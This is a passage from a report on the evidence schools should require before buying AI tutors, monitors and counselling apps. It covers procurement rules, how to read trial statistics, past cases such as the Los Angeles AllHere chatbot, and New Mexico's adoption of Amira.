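# What evidence schools should require before buying AI for children

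## What schools are buying and how a claim about it can be tested

Schools in the United States and England are buying AI software to teach children, watch for signs that they are in danger, or talk with them about how they feel. *Schools Spend Billions on AI* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the American market for AI in education came to about $2.5 billion in 2025 and that Grand View Research expects it to pass $15 billion by 2033. The seller usually knows much more about the product than the school does. An evidence threshold is the minimum proof of benefit and safety that a buyer requires before a given step, such as a pilot or a district-wide contract. People disagree sharply about where to set this threshold.

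### Tutors, monitors and counsellors

An AI tutor is software that uses AI to teach a pupil directly, usually through conversation or spoken response. One example is Amira, from the San Francisco company Amira Learning. A child reads aloud to an on-screen avatar, and the software uses speech recognition to find errors and gives immediate feedback. The North Dakota Department of Public Instruction's *Amira Learning* explains that the software also produces a report that helps the teacher place pupils in reading groups. The authority that pays for Amira is buying practice for the child and a diagnosis for the teacher, and it expects better test scores.

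An AI tutor's failures tend to be easy to miss. Wendy Graham, a mother and teacher in New Mexico, described two in LA School Report's *AI Tutors Not Yet a Replacement for Humans, Research Says*. When her daughter stumbled over the word "usually", the AI tutor Amira had her spend time defining it, though she knew the meaning and had only misread the letters. Her son looked at the screen and refused to start. Both children lost reading time, though neither came to harm, and the state lost money it could have spent on something else. Such failures can also affect some pupils more than others. Sequeira describes a teacher piloting an AI tool who noticed that it misread or penalised pupils still learning English.

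The word "tutor" covers a wide range of products. Chris Agnew, who directs research on AI in schools at Stanford's SCALE Initiative, points out in the initiative's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* that some "AI tutoring" is a human tutor getting suggestions from software during the lesson. That is not an AI tutor in the sense used here, and good results from it are not evidence for a product that a child uses alone.

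An AI monitor scans pupils' writing, browsing or images and alerts staff to possible danger. Gaggle, for instance, scans activity on the accounts and devices that schools issue. The product's promise is that adults will learn of a threat or a suicide plan in time to act. Pupils didn't ask for it and may hardly notice it. A monitor can fail by flagging a child who is in no danger or by missing one who is. Students and parents in Arizona and Kansas have also raised an objection that would apply even if every alert were correct. Sequeira reports that they have sued their districts over Gaggle, claiming that the scanning violated their constitutional rights.

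An AI counsellor is a conversational system offered to pupils for emotional support or mental health. For example, a district might license a chat app for its secondary schools. A 14-year-old types at eleven at night that she can't face tomorrow. The app replies with questions and a breathing exercise, and alerts a member of staff if her messages suggest that she may hurt herself. Pupils can get an answer at any hour, and the school reaches more children than its own counsellors have time for. But the app's reply could make a pupil feel worse, or no adult might hear about a crisis. A child might also stop looking for human help because the app seems to be enough, which would be much harder to notice. An app with this kind of alert includes a monitor, so it can make any of the mistakes a monitor can, in addition to its own.

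### Who buys, and in what steps

In the United States the usual buyer is the school district, the local body that runs public schools. Newark's school board approved Amira in June 2025 as a test to identify struggling readers, according to Chalkbeat's *Newark Public Schools adopts AI literacy screener* (2025). Some states also buy directly, as North Dakota does through a contract with Amira Learning for pupils' licences. Oklahoma negotiated discounted prices with ten suppliers of reading software and lets local bodies buy on those terms, according to OMES's *CPO Announcement* (2025), a notice from the state's central purchasing office. New Mexico required schools to assess their youngest pupils with Amira three times a year, but has since allowed an alternative after parents objected. A teacher may therefore be using a product chosen by district or state officials.

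In England a school buys for itself, or an academy trust (a charity that runs state-funded schools outside local-authority control) buys for its schools. The Department for Education's *Buying procedures and procurement law for schools* treats purchases under £10,000 as low value, those up to £40,000 as medium and anything above that as high. Three quotes are enough for a low- or medium-value purchase, but a high-value one needs an advertised contract and a formal process. The Key's *How to buy goods, works or services* notes that the department prefers schools to try a framework (a standing agreement with suppliers) first. Because the procedure depends on price, a £9,000 counselling app can go through a less formal process than £50,000 worth of desks.

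Central government in England also funds the development of new products. In April 2026 it offered up to eight organisations £300,000 each to develop AI tutors for pupils in Years 9 and 10 (ages 13 to 15), with tools to reach schools from 2027, according to the UK government's *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. It has since picked the eight. Their contracts do not cover supplying the finished tools to schools, which would be a separate purchase. The contract notice, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, describes the AI tutors now on the market as limited in "quantity, scope and evidence base". The government is also writing national benchmarks for AI tutors, but the programme's public page, *AI Classroom Tutors*, says these are not currently meant to tell schools which tools are suitable.

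*How District Leaders Make Edtech Purchasing Decisions* (McLemore and Rae, 2024), an article sponsored by the education technology association ISTE, describes four stages of a purchase, drawing on a 2022 study of more than 225 decision-makers in American districts. A district identifies a need, draws up a shortlist and checks it for privacy and technical fit, tries out a few products through demonstrations and classroom pilots, and then signs a contract. Evidence ought to come from the pilot, but pilots are often weak. Districts run short of time, collect feedback without much structure, and hesitate to drop a product on which they have already spent money and effort.

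Sumner County, Tennessee, tried Coursemojo, an AI tool for teaching literacy, for five days in one sixth-grade classroom and then piloted it in half of its sixth-grade classrooms. To turn a pilot like this into a proper experiment, a district would only need to choose the classrooms at random and compare the two halves' reading scores at the end.

In most formal vetting, Sequeira reports, the vendor signs a data agreement, fills in a security questionnaire and passes legal, privacy and security reviews. None of these steps measures whether children learn more. Pennsylvania's education department does tell schools to assess whether an AI tool improves performance, but that leaves open how to assess it.

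### Testing a claim: an invented reading tutor

Suppose a district gives a new AI reading tutor to all its eight-year-olds, and their average score on a reading test rises from 500 in autumn to 532 in spring. The vendor advertises a gain of 32 points, but eight-year-olds get better at reading over a year with or without the tutor. To learn what the tutor added, the district needs a comparison group of similar pupils who take the same test without using the tutor.

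Finding similar pupils to compare is hard. If teachers volunteer to use the tutor, its pupils will tend to have keener teachers and might have pulled ahead anyway. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) describes a study of LitLab, a tool that scores young children's reading aloud. Pupils in an Arkansas district whose teachers used it finished about two to three months ahead of typical growth and scored higher on the state test than similar pupils. However, the researchers did not assign anyone at random. Matching pupils can account for measured differences, such as earlier test scores, but a teacher's enthusiasm is rarely measured. Accelerate, whose programme funded the study, calls the result promising and wants further study of so large an effect over so short a time, which seems about right.

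A randomised trial gets round the problem by assigning pupils, classes or schools by chance. Say the invented district has 400 eight-year-olds and draws lots, so that 200 get the tutor and 200 carry on as before. Keen teachers, bookish parents and everything else that nobody measured should now be spread roughly evenly across the two groups. In spring the scores look like this:

| Group | Pupils | Average score |
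|---|---|---|
| No tutor | 200 | 530 |
| Tutor, everyone | 200 | 532 |
| Tutor, regular users only | 20 | 550 |
| Tutor, everyone else | 180 | 530 |

The tutor group is 2 points ahead. To compare that gap with results from other tests, researchers divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around the average. The result is called an effect size. If the SD is 40 points, the effect size is 2 ÷ 40, or 0.05 SD. This is the intent-to-treat result, because it compares everyone who was randomly assigned the tutor with everyone who was not, whether or not they used it.

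The vendor would rather talk about the 20 regular users, who beat the comparison group by 20 points. That is an effect size of 0.5 SD, ten times the overall effect. Using that number is misleading for two reasons. First, even if the tutor did raise those 20 children's scores by 20 points each, the district paid for 200 licences, so the average gain per licence is still 2 points. Second, the tutor may not have raised their scores at all. Suppose the comparison group had also averaged 532. The regular users, at 550, would still have beaten it by 18 points, even though the tutor had added nothing overall. The most likely explanation would be that the 20 were already strong readers. The comparison group would have strong readers too, but they had no tutor to log in to, so usage records couldn't identify them.

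Real claims often cover only the pupils who used a product regularly. North Dakota's education department reports an average gain of 15 points on the 2024 state test for third-graders who read with Amira for more than 20 minutes a week. That figure does not show the average gain across all the licences the state bought. Laurence Holt's *The 5 Percent Problem*, published in Education Next, collects similar cases from mathematics software. Researchers at Khan Academy, a popular practice website, reported an effect of 0.26 SD for the 4.7% of pupils who used the program as recommended. If the whole effect was real and nobody else gained anything, the average across all pupils was about 0.01 SD.

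A district needs to know what will happen to its pupils if it buys a product, so it needs an intent-to-treat analysis, which includes pupils who were given access but never logged in. There can be many such pupils. The National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026) describes two trials in which 40% to 47% of the pupils left to work alone never used the AI platform. A vendor can fairly object that this analysis judges the product partly by pupils who didn't use it, and the objection is reasonable when a scientist wants to know what the product can do at its best.

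The number of pupils matters as well. With 200 in each group, chance alone could easily produce a 2-point gap, and the invented result is compatible with anything from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 10. To detect a true effect of 0.05 SD reliably, by the usual statistical standards, a simple trial would need more than 6,000 pupils in each group. It would need fewer if the researchers adjusted for autumn scores, and more if they assigned whole classes instead of individual pupils. A single district's pilot can therefore reveal a large benefit or serious harm, but it will usually miss a small benefit.

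Buyers tend to have a usage report and a satisfaction survey instead. Time spent on a program doesn't show that a pupil has learned anything. K-12 Dive reports that Khan Academy analysed transcripts from Khanmigo, its AI tutor, and found many pupils simply typing "idk" ("I don't know"). A researcher interviewed by Stanford University (2026) advises teachers who use one such practice platform to track the skills pupils master rather than the hours they put in. Mastery is a better guide for teachers, but a buyer still needs to know whether the pupils would have mastered those skills without the software.

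Teachers may like a product for reasons other than how much pupils learn, such as the hour of marking it saves. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know*, describes a recent review of research that found good evidence of this kind of benefit but much less evidence that pupils learn more. Dissatisfaction doesn't prove that a product failed, either. Baltimore County is phasing out Amira, which once got credit there for raising test scores, while parents call for less screen time, according to Griffith (2026), in *Baltimore County schools phase out AI reading bot*.

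Some products also sort children, and average results are not enough to evaluate that sorting. Suppose the invented tutor flags pupils who may have a serious reading difficulty. Of the 200 pupils who use it, 20 have one. The software flags 30 pupils and is right about 15 of them. The other 15 are false alarms, and it misses 5 pupils who have a difficulty. Teachers will discover the false alarms when they sit down with those children. They won't discover the missed cases unless somebody tests the 170 pupils the software did not flag, and hardly any pilot does that. A stricter setting would reduce false alarms but usually miss more children. The same trade-off applies to AI monitors, where errors can affect a child's safety.

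### Whether it works, whether it is safe, whether it is lawful

Buyers often treat three separate questions as one. Efficacy is whether the product does what the school bought it for. Safety is whether it harms the children who use it or the children it monitors, for instance by giving a distressed pupil dangerous advice. Data compliance is whether the school and the vendor may lawfully collect, keep and use what the product records.

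A good answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. Robbins (2026), in *APS keeps AI reading tool as Santa Fe pauses over privacy fears*, reports that Santa Fe's schools paused Amira over privacy in August 2026 while Albuquerque's kept it. Santa Fe could be right about the recordings even if the software teaches reading well. Merod (2026), in *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft*, describes legally enforceable protections for student and teacher data, open to every American district from November. A product could meet all of them and still teach nothing, or respond badly when a child confides in it.

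When schools vet AI products, they focus mostly on data compliance, probably because it has laws and a form to sign. This report covers efficacy and safety, which have far fewer rules and procedures.

The argument over how much proof to demand grew louder in 2026. Parents in New York City have been campaigning for a moratorium on AI in classrooms, according to Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools*. In October the city barred 38 products, among them a chatbot that its own Education Department had built, as Chalkbeat's *NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools* (2026) revealed. There are four main positions:

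- Schools should buy promising products now, measure the results in use and drop what fails.
- The proof a school demands should rise with the stakes, so that a counsellor faces a higher bar than a spelling game.
- No product should reach pupils until an accredited independent body has certified that it meets set safety criteria.
- Schools should keep student-facing AI, meaning AI that pupils themselves use, out of the classroom until sound studies have shown that it helps children and does not harm them.

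## How schools have chosen technology so far

Schools were buying teaching software long before it could hold a conversation, and they rarely measured whether children learned more with it. When researchers measured this carefully, the results were discouraging, but most buyers didn't change how they chose software.

### A national trial of classroom software

In the No Child Left Behind Act, the American education law of 2002, Congress ordered the best early test of classroom software. *Effectiveness of Reading and Mathematics Software Products* (Dynarski, Agodini and colleagues, 2007) tested 16 products in 132 schools across 33 districts during the 2004–05 school year. Vendors submitted their own products, and the selection favoured those with some earlier evidence behind them. Twelve of the 16 had won or been nominated for awards, so a sensible buyer might well have picked these products.

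Within each school, the researchers randomly assigned teachers either to use a product or to teach as they normally did, so they were comparing classes in the same building, with the same head and similar families. The study included 439 teachers and more than 9,000 pupils. The products taught reading in first and fourth grade, mathematics in sixth grade, and algebra. Classes with software did not score significantly higher on the spring tests in any of these four groups. The average differences ranged from −0.06 SD in algebra to +0.07 SD in sixth-grade mathematics.

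Vendors had some reasonable complaints. The report gave one average for each group of products, so bad programs could have masked a good one, and the teachers were in their first year with unfamiliar software. In a second year of the study, which partly addressed these complaints, Campuzano, Dynarski and colleagues (2009) reported on ten products separately and found a significant gain for one, a fourth-grade reading program. (Even if all ten had been useless, the chance of at least one such gain would have been roughly one in five.) Teachers' extra year of experience did not reliably improve results, which rose in algebra but fell in sixth-grade mathematics.

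An average effect near zero doesn't prove that every product is useless, but it should have led buyers to expect that a program they knew only by reputation would probably do very little. There is little sign that it did. Gabriel and Richtel (2011), in the New York Times article *Inflating the Software Report Card*, reported that school officials often bought on personal impressions and marketing, in a market for classroom software then worth about $2.2 billion a year. Buyers did have an excuse, because the versions in the trial were about two years old by the time the first results came out, and a vendor could always say that the new one was better.

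### iPads in Los Angeles

In 2013 the Los Angeles Unified School District, the second-largest in the country, announced that it would give an iPad to each of its roughly 650,000 pupils. The plan would cost more than $1 billion, including the wireless networks that the tablets needed. John Deasy, then the superintendent, presented it as a matter of civil rights, because poor children would get the same device that richer children already had. The tablets would carry a new curriculum from the publisher Pearson.

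Pearson had not yet written most of that curriculum when the school board approved the first purchase, so nobody had tested whether children learned from it. Officials could check that an iPad switched on and lasted through a school day, but the main uncertainty was the curriculum, and they had only samples of it to judge.

The district started with 47 schools and could have used this first phase as a test. Within weeks, about 300 pupils had found a way round the security filters. The American Institutes for Research, which the district hired to evaluate the first year, visited 245 classrooms and saw one teacher using the Pearson lessons. The board approved a second round of purchases months before the evaluation was ready.

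The district stopped buying under the contract in 2014, amid questions about officials' contacts with Apple and Pearson before the bidding opened. The FBI investigated how the district had awarded the contracts, and nobody was charged. *Lessons Learned About Bold Tech Initiatives From the LAUSD Chief's Departure* (Peetz Stephens, Prothero and Vilcarino, 2026) lists a slow rollout, low uptake in classrooms and a lack of teacher training among the plan's problems. A pilot can find problems like low uptake within a term, even without a comparison group, but this helps only if the buyer waits for the results before ordering more.

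### The chatbot Ed

Ten years later the same district bought a chatbot called Ed from AllHere, a small company in Boston. The two-year, $6.2 million contract began on 1 July 2023 and had three optional one-year renewals, according to LA School Report. Ed, which appeared as a smiling sun, was supposed to answer families' questions about grades and tests in many languages, send reminders, and direct each pupil to suitable lessons. Alberto Carvalho, the superintendent, promised it would "accelerate learning at a level never seen before", as Education Week (2024) reported.

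AllHere had beaten two other bidders. A panel would have scored the bids under the district's rules, according to Government Technology's *FBI Raids LAUSD Superintendent's Home in AI-Related Probe*. Yet the company had little experience with AI and was best known for sending families automated messages, such as absence alerts. A senior official later defended the choice by citing favourable press coverage of AllHere and its founder. The district also planned to market Ed to other school systems with AllHere and share the profits, which gave it a reason to promote the product before anyone knew whether it worked.

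Carvalho unveiled Ed on 20 March 2024. He said that 55,000 pupils in 101 schools would have it immediately as a pilot, and the whole district by autumn, according to *AllHere Set Meeting With LAUSD Leaders Months Before Landing $6.2M Chatbot Deal* (Keierleber and Moore, 2026). Later accounts described a pilot in only a few schools, each with a sample of pupils and parents. Pupils who typed in questions at the launch got "rather boilerplate but potentially helpful answers", according to *LAUSD shelves its hyped AI chatbot to help students* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). When Ed did not recognise a question, it might tell the pupil to ask a teacher.

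On 14 June 2024, AllHere sent most of its staff home without pay, and the district switched Ed off the same day. The district had paid the company about $3 million. Officials say they received the services they paid for, but Keierleber and Moore found this hard to confirm. A former AllHere engineer alleged that the chatbot had shared pupils' personal information with outside companies unnecessarily, and that district officials had ignored his warning. Carvalho promised a task force to find out what had gone wrong and expected it to finish in about three months. About 19 months later, the task force had published nothing.

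In November 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. It alleges that she told investors AllHere had made about $3.7 million in 2020, when it had made about $11,000, and falsely listed New York City's schools as a customer. She pleaded not guilty. By April 2025 she was in talks with prosecutors to resolve the case, according to Law360's *USA v. Smith-Grffin* (2024). Keierleber and Moore checked the court file in March 2026 and found no activity since a 60-day postponement in September 2025.

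The FBI searched Carvalho's home and office in February 2026, in an investigation tied at least partly to the AllHere deal, and he resigned in June. Blume (2026) reported in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation* that prosecutors had not charged him and that he has denied any wrongdoing.

Blaming the district for missing the alleged fraud would be unfair, because the alleged victims were investors, who had put nearly $10 million into the company and had far more reason to study its accounts. The district could much more easily have found out whether Ed helped pupils. It has described the chatbot's reminders as part of its answer to chronic absence, and it already records attendance every day. It could have randomly chosen which schools got Ed first and compared absences at the end of a term. The company collapsed before anyone learned whether the product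 worked, so the episode provides little evidence on whether such a chatbot could help.

### What buyers rely on

There is surprisingly little research on how districts choose technology, given how much they spend on it. In *Fostering Market Efficiency in K-12 Ed-tech Procurement*, Morrison, Ross and colleagues (2014) surveyed district staff and suppliers and found that buyers wanted rigorous evidence but seldom had it, so they relied on peers' recommendations and small pilots of their own. The Gates Foundation's *Buying blind* says that buyers of AI products similarly rely on vendors' demonstrations, peers' referrals, cost and brand recognition. However, it is an invitation to a researcher to study the question, so it is better read as informed opinion than as a finding.

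A demonstration can mislead a school even when the vendor is honest. Suppose an AI tutor gives a bad explanation in one conversation out of 20. A vendor who chooses the examples will naturally show ten good ones. If a sceptical superintendent chooses the ten questions herself, there is still about a 60% chance that she will see no mistake (0.95 to the power of 10). If the district's pupils then have 1,000 conversations a day, about 50 will include a bad explanation.

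Demonstrations are also usually run by a vendor's employee, who knows how to phrase a question and what to do when the first answer is unhelpful, whereas a bored 12-year-old may type two words and give up, as the Khanmigo transcripts showed. A demonstration doesn't compare the software with what the school already does, so the software's comments on an essay may impress everyone in the room and still be no better than the comments pupils get from their teacher. It also doesn't show whether a pupil can solve a similar problem alone a week later, which is what the school is paying for.

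Recommendations from other districts have a different weakness. A colleague who has used a product for a year can say whether the logins work and whether the company answers the phone, which is useful and hard to learn from a sales pitch. But without a comparison group, she doesn't know whether her pupils learned more, and asking five such colleagues doesn't help much. Rachel White, who studies school superintendents at the University of Texas at Austin, told Peetz Stephens and colleagues that even a trusted person's recommendation does not replace a district's own checks.

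The AllHere case shows how little a reference can reveal. Miami-Dade's school board gave the company a $1.89 million contract in October 2022. If Los Angeles had asked for a reference the following summer, Miami-Dade could have described eight or nine months with a text-messaging service, a forerunner of the chatbot. It could not have known that AllHere would abandon the contract, or that the school board would move in November 2024 to bar the company from its schools for three years.

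Even expert advice on pilots can leave out the comparison group. Natalie Milman, a professor of educational technology leadership at George Washington University, recommended that districts test a tool with a smaller group and collect feedback from its intended users. Such a pilot will show whether pupils can use the tool and whether teachers want it, but not what it adds to learning.

### Why they still rely on it

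These choices are harder than they may look from outside. Sequeira cites a finding by Instructure, the company that makes the learning platform Canvas, that the average district has access to 3,001 digital tools. Spending an hour on each would take one full-time employee about a year and a half. Many districts have nobody whose job is research. Federal pandemic money has run out, budgets are shrinking, and some districts feel they are falling behind if they are not using AI, according to Dacia Toll, a co-founder of Coursemojo. Carol Birks, the superintendent in Allentown, Pennsylvania, complained that the whole burden of deciding falls on the individual district.

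A demonstration is free and takes an afternoon. A trial large enough to detect a small gain would need more pupils than many districts have in a whole grade, and the vendor might change the product before the trial finished. A district is probably right to skip the trial for a cheap tool that could do little harm. For an expensive product, reading an existing study costs less than running a trial, but usually no such study exists.

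Instructure and the nonprofit InnovateEDU looked for such studies in early 2026. They took 150 of the tools that American schools opened most often between August and December 2025, according to usage data from a free browser extension. They then searched for published research that recognised outside reviewers had checked against the federal government's four levels of evidence. Instructure's *As AI and Screen Time Scrutiny Rise* (2026) gives the results:

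| Strongest evidence found | Share of tools built for education |
|---|---|
| Level I (the strongest) | 2% |
| Level II | 5% |
| Level III | 14% |
| Level IV (the weakest) | 19% |
| None | 60% |

Of the educational tools schools use, 40% had evidence at some level, compared with only 2% of the general consumer products they also use. Nearly half of the educational tools with evidence were at Level IV. According to Government Technology's *Study Finds Most Common Ed-Tech Tools Not Backed by Evidence*, a product can reach that level without any results, as long as a well-defined study is planned or under way. Only about one educational tool in five had evidence that it had helped pupils.

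A product without a published study may still work, and the popular tools in these figures are not a random sample of what is on sale. Instructure also has a commercial interest, and it used the same announcement to advertise the evidence for Canvas. Still, it would not obviously gain from making the whole market look bad, and its earlier counts were similar. Langreo (2023) reported in *The Most Popular Ed-Tech Products Don’t Meet Research Standards* that about a quarter of the 100 most-used tools met the federal requirements in 2023. eSchool News (2025) reported that 45% of the 40 most-used tools met them in 2025. The samples differ too much to show a trend.

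The position is worse for AI. In *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (September 2026), EdReports, a nonprofit that reviews teaching materials, examined what ten American suppliers say publicly about their AI products. It picked four large publishers, three mid-sized ones and three companies that began with digital products, so the ten do not represent the whole market. Only one cited evidence from an outside evaluator that its AI tool had improved pupils' results. Almost all said that teachers trusted, loved or used their products, but in nearly every case a reader could not tell how the company had measured this.

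EdReports also found that some companies advertise the AI version of a program with results from good studies done before the AI was added. Those results don't show whether the AI helps, though a district might reasonably think they do. Suppose the old program gave pupils graded practice problems and the new one also explains the answers on request. Only a study of the new version can show whether pupils now learn more, or whether they ask for the explanation straight away and do less of the practice that made the old program work.

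Districts also have less independent advice than they once did on whether a product helps children learn. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media and technology for children, had rated more than 2,800 educational products for their learning potential. In January 2026 it paused those reviews to concentrate on the risks that AI products pose to children, which may well be the more urgent job.

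In September 2026 the US Department of Education told schools to judge products by what pupils learn rather than how much they use them, and to ask for evidence at renewal as well as at first purchase. According to *AI is now part of the edtech stack* (Casagrande, 2026), the department also said that schools should expect vendors to publish independent evaluations. If the ten suppliers that EdReports examined are at all typical, most districts that ask for such an evaluation of an AI product will find that none exists. They will then have to do without the product, test it themselves, or buy it without evidence that it works.

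## The case for buying now and testing in use

People who favour buying now think that a district that finds no independent evaluation of an AI product would gain little by waiting for one, and that the children in its classrooms today would lose out. A six-year-old who is falling behind in reading needs help this year. Congress ordered a trial of classroom software in January 2002, and the last results came out in 2009, when a child who had been in first grade at the start was in eighth.

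AI strengthens the argument, because a vendor can replace the model behind a tutor overnight. If a trial starts one September and publishes its results two summers later, the software it tested may no longer be on sale. Waiting doesn't keep children away from AI either. EdSurge's *Does an AI Pause Protect Students, or Leave Some Behind?* (2026) cites a survey in which more than half of the teenagers whose schools had blocked an AI tool turned to their own devices. A school that buys a tutor for a year can at least find out how its own pupils get on with it. If the tutor is useless, the school cancels and has lost a year's licence fees, but if it works, it helps children who would otherwise have moved on before any trial published results.

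The argument for buying now is good as long as the product has a decent chance of working, the school measures the results, and failure costs only money. But pupils lose nothing by waiting if the product doesn't help them, and after the 2007 trial a buyer should take that possibility seriously. A bad reading tutor mostly wastes time and money, but if an app gives a suicidal teenager a bad answer, cancelling the contract won't undo the harm.

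Trials don't have to take seven years, either. Researchers began testing Khanmigo in Tennessee schools in 2024 and published their results in August 2026, though the product changed partway through. A district can often run a trial without delaying the rollout. Few districts can train all their teachers at once, so some schools will start later anyway, and the district can draw lots to decide which go first. Los Angeles could have done this with Ed.

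### Testing a product while it changes

Alicea and McCormick (2026) make a careful version of this case in *AI is rapidly changing education and research needs to keep up*, published by the Brookings Institution in July 2026. They argue that a randomised trial assumes a stable product that schools use consistently. Most early AI tools don't fit that description, because developers keep updating the models and rewording the prompts, and users keep changing how they use the tools. They propose "implementation R&D", short, repeated rounds of trying a tool in real classrooms, collecting feedback and revising it, before anyone pays for a large trial.

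Suppose a company has a new reading tutor. It would first check whether seven-year-olds can use it. Then it would check whether the tutor changes behaviour as intended, for example whether children go back and reread a word after a correction or skip it. If they skip it, there is no point yet in measuring reading scores. The company would run a large trial only once the design had settled and early results looked good. Alicea and McCormick also want researchers to choose a method that suits the question, which often means a cheap experiment inside the software, such as an A/B test. The software randomly gives some users version A and others version B. One continuing study uses an A/B test to compare the standard version of an AI coaching tool for teachers with one that emphasises student-centred teaching.

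An A/B test can be a very good randomised trial, but it only compares two versions of the same product. Suppose children gain 4 points on a reading test with version A and 6 with version B, while children who spend the same time in an ordinary reading lesson gain 8. The company will release version B and report an improvement, even though the school would have done better to buy neither.

Alicea and McCormick say implementation R&D is a foundation for trials but no substitute for them, and they want it to happen before a tool reaches large numbers of schools. Their article therefore supports small, early, closely watched purchases. A vendor who cited it to sell a statewide contract would be overstating its argument.

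### Logic models and lower tiers

Buyers can organise this kind of testing around a logic model, a short account of how a product is supposed to lead to a benefit. *Measuring Artificial Intelligence in Education* (2025), from the American education nonprofit Bellwether, recommends that schools and developers write one. A logic model has four parts. For the reading tutor, the inputs are licences, headsets and training. The activity is reading aloud to the software three times a week. The outputs are things the software can count at once, such as minutes of reading, and the outcome is that children read more fluently by summer. Bellwether complains that most AI tools are judged on outputs because they are easy to count.

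Writing a logic model takes an afternoon and can expose a failure early. LA School Report describes a study in which pupils were supposed to use an AI tutor for an hour a week but averaged about two minutes in one district and five in another. Those districts could tell that something had gone wrong without waiting for the spring test. But a logic model is only a hypothesis. The tutor may add nothing even if every step sounds sensible and every child does the reading.

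Bellwether's *State Education Agency Resource Guide* (2026) suggests that for fast-changing AI tools, states can rely on the two lower tiers of the federal evidence scale, which it says allow flexibility "without compromising on evidence". That is hard to accept for Level IV, the lowest tier, which requires no results. Meeting Level IV is a reasonable condition for entering a pilot, but a district-wide contract based on it would rely on a promise that the tool will work.

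The National Education Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Colorado Boulder, published a hostile review of the 2025 report. Robinson (2025), in *NEPC Review*, objects that the report assumes AI belongs in schools and covers only how to make it work. The report also doesn't explain how Bellwether chose the experts it interviewed, who seem to have come mostly from technology, business and nonprofits. Robinson's most useful point concerns "dark logic", evaluators' term for the ways a programme might do harm. If a logic model traces only the hoped-for benefits, people have no reason to look for other effects.

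Robinson ends by calling the report marketing disguised as guidance. That seems too harsh, since Bellwether warns that some tools may damage learning and says randomised trials are still essential. The report does lack a dark logic model, but one is easy to add. For the reading tutor, it might predict that children will guess at words until the software accepts one, or that the teacher will hear them read less often. The school can then measure both during the pilot.

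### Amira in New Mexico

The best-known recent fight over an early purchase concerns Amira in New Mexico. The state's schools had been using a reading test from Istation, which merged with Amira Learning in June 2024. From the start of the 2025–26 school year, the state required the combined product for every child from kindergarten to second grade, at a cost of about $2.7 million a year. *AI in K-12 Education* (Ortiz, 2026), a brief by the legislature's education staff, found it unclear how the education department had vetted the software. The state also appeared to have no formal way to judge whether Amira was meeting its goals.

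*Will Kids Pay the Price for AI Panic?* is the strongest defence of the purchase. Its author, Jaime Casap, a former Google executive, argues that schools should judge each tool on its own evidence. New Mexico's fourth-graders have the lowest reading scores in the country, so missing a struggling reader there is harmful. New York City and Los Angeles have restricted generative tools such as chatbots. Amira, by contrast, listens to a child read and marks the errors, and Casap fears that parents and politicians will reject it merely because people call it AI. He points out that Amira flagged 16.7% of first-graders as showing signs of dyslexia, in line with national estimates. The previous screener had flagged 45%, often, he says, because a child's first language wasn't English.

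Casap is right that a reading test and an open-ended chatbot need separate decisions, but the dyslexia figures are weaker evidence than he suggests. A flag rate near the national estimate shows that Amira flags a believable number of children, but they may not be the right children. Picking 167 of every 1,000 first-graders by lottery would match the estimate just as well. If 150 of the 1,000 had dyslexia, the lottery would find about 25 and miss 125. To learn how Amira compares, specialists would have to assess a random sample of children, including some the software did not flag. Assessing a few hundred children would probably cost a fraction of one year's contract.

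Judging each tool separately also means judging each of its uses separately, and Amira is a tutor, a reading test and a dyslexia screener. Ortiz lists 96% agreement between Amira and human raters, which is a good sign for the reading test but is little evidence for the tutor or the dyslexia flags. Robbins (2026) reports in *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* that Albuquerque's officials credit Amira with the district's best first- and second-grade reading scores since at least 2021. That comparison has no control group, and the test changed when Amira replaced Istation's version.

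Sally DeRadke, whose child attends school in Albuquerque, told Robbins that the software had collected her child's voice data for a year without her knowledge or consent. She wants her child tested for learning difficulties, but not by AI. In August 2026, campaigners brought the Albuquerque school board nearly 800 signatures calling for an immediate halt. Jones, a reporter for The Paper in Albuquerque, describes their complaints about voice data, possible bias against children who are not native English speakers, and an opt-out form that never mentioned AI. The district had also extended weekly recordings to third-graders and four-year-olds, whom the state's requirement did not cover.

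Better reading scores would not answer a complaint about consent, but evidence could settle the complaint about accents. Amira Learning's *Amira Equity White Paper* reports reliability scores of at least 0.90 for nearly every grade and group of pupils. However, reliability measures consistency, so a test that marked down the same accent every time could still score highly. Parents need to know how often the software and a trained human listener disagree about children who speak with an accent, and whether the software scores those children higher or lower than the listener does.

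The objections changed how schools use Amira. The company deleted Albuquerque's recordings from earlier school years, and the district now deletes new assessment recordings within 48 hours. The state let districts use a paper test or apply to use another assessment, and by 1 September, 18 of its 189 districts and charter schools had chosen alternatives (Romero, 2026, *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools*). The same article describes a letter in which 35 state lawmakers asked what testing would catch "model drift", meaning changes in Amira's behaviour after the company trains it on children's recordings. The company disputes the concern (Willis, 2026, *Amira pushes back on New Mexico lawmakers*). The state has since proposed a privacy rule that would allow some AI training and leave existing contracts unchanged (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico student privacy proposal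 would allow some AI training*).

New Mexico bought the software but had no plan for finding out whether it worked. It gave the software to every young child in the state's public schools at once, which left no comparison group.

### Paying for results

An outcomes-based contract is meant to make early buying less of a gamble by tying part of the vendor's fee to what pupils achieve. FutureEd, a think tank at Georgetown University, calls it "the closest one can get to a money-back guarantee in education". The Southern Education Foundation, a nonprofit, has been running pilots of these contracts in American districts, starting with mathematics tutoring, as Education Week (2023) reported. The steps are roughly these:

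1. The district chooses the pupils, for instance everyone in second to fourth grade who reads below grade level, and records their starting scores.
2. The district and the vendor agree on a measure and a goal, such as a gain of 30 points on the spring reading test.
3. They agree how much pupils will use the product and what the school will provide, such as time and devices. Otherwise the vendor can blame the school for a poor result, sometimes rightly.
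4. They decide how much of the payment is at risk.
5. In spring, somebody checks the scores and works out the bill. This should be the district's own testing office or an outside analyst, using a test that the vendor neither sells nor scores.

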